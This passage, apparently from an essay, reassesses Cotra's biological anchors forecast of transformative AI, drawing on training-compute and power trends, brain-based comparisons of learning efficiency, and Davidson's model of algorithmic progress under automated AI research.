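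By then, models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they hadn't made the economy double every two and a half years, as Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires. This is weak evidence against the adjusted lifetime anchor, because 10²⁸ FLOP was only the middle of a wide range and companies need time to put a new model to use. The models' abilities don't clearly count for or against the higher anchors, because those anchors are estimates of how much compute would be enough for transformative AI, not of what a model should be able to do with a thousandth of that amount.

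The largest training run is also becoming a worse measure of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute. This estimate counts only the final run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments. Cotra's model does not account for experiments separately.

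Physical compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. The total computing power of new AI chips grows only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest training runs have needed a growing share of the chips or more time on them. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027. Electricity is another limit. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre sites companies have discussed for 2030 could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

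At the top of that range, the genome anchor's requirement could be met if algorithms were 10,000 times more efficient than in 2020. If efficiency tripled every year, it would be about 59,000 times higher by 2030. At the bottom, algorithms would need to be 300,000 times more efficient, which would take until late 2031 at the same rate. Power limits alone therefore don't rule out meeting the requirement in the early 2030s.

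### What the brain suggests about future efficiency

A brain also shows how little computation learning can take. Forecasters can use it to ask how much more efficient AI training could become, which is a different question from when AI will arrive. Grok 4's training took about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP of a brain's first 32 years, and a training run on trend in late 2026 would take 5,000 times the brain's total. If a model trained at that scale could do only what one educated person can, the brain would show that training could take far less computation. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would close a 5,000-fold gap in under eight years.

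The size of the gap is very uncertain. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, implies that training Grok 4 took from five to 50,000 times as much computation as a person's brain performs in its first 32 years. The comparison also leaves out whatever evolution contributed in advance. And a language model contains far more facts than any one person knows, so some of its extra computation goes toward knowledge that a brain doesn't have.

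This kind of estimate matters for forecasting what happens once AI does most AI research. In Crox's version of Davidson's model, algorithms become 1 million to 10 million times more efficient in about two years around the point of full automation. A 5,000-fold gap accounts for less than four of those six or seven orders of magnitude. Unless bigger training runs had widened the gap by then, AI would have to learn much more efficiently than people do. This may be possible, given Yudkowsky's arguments about slow neurons and wasted energy, since evolution need not have produced the most efficient design. But no existing system proves it possible, as the brain does for human-level efficiency.
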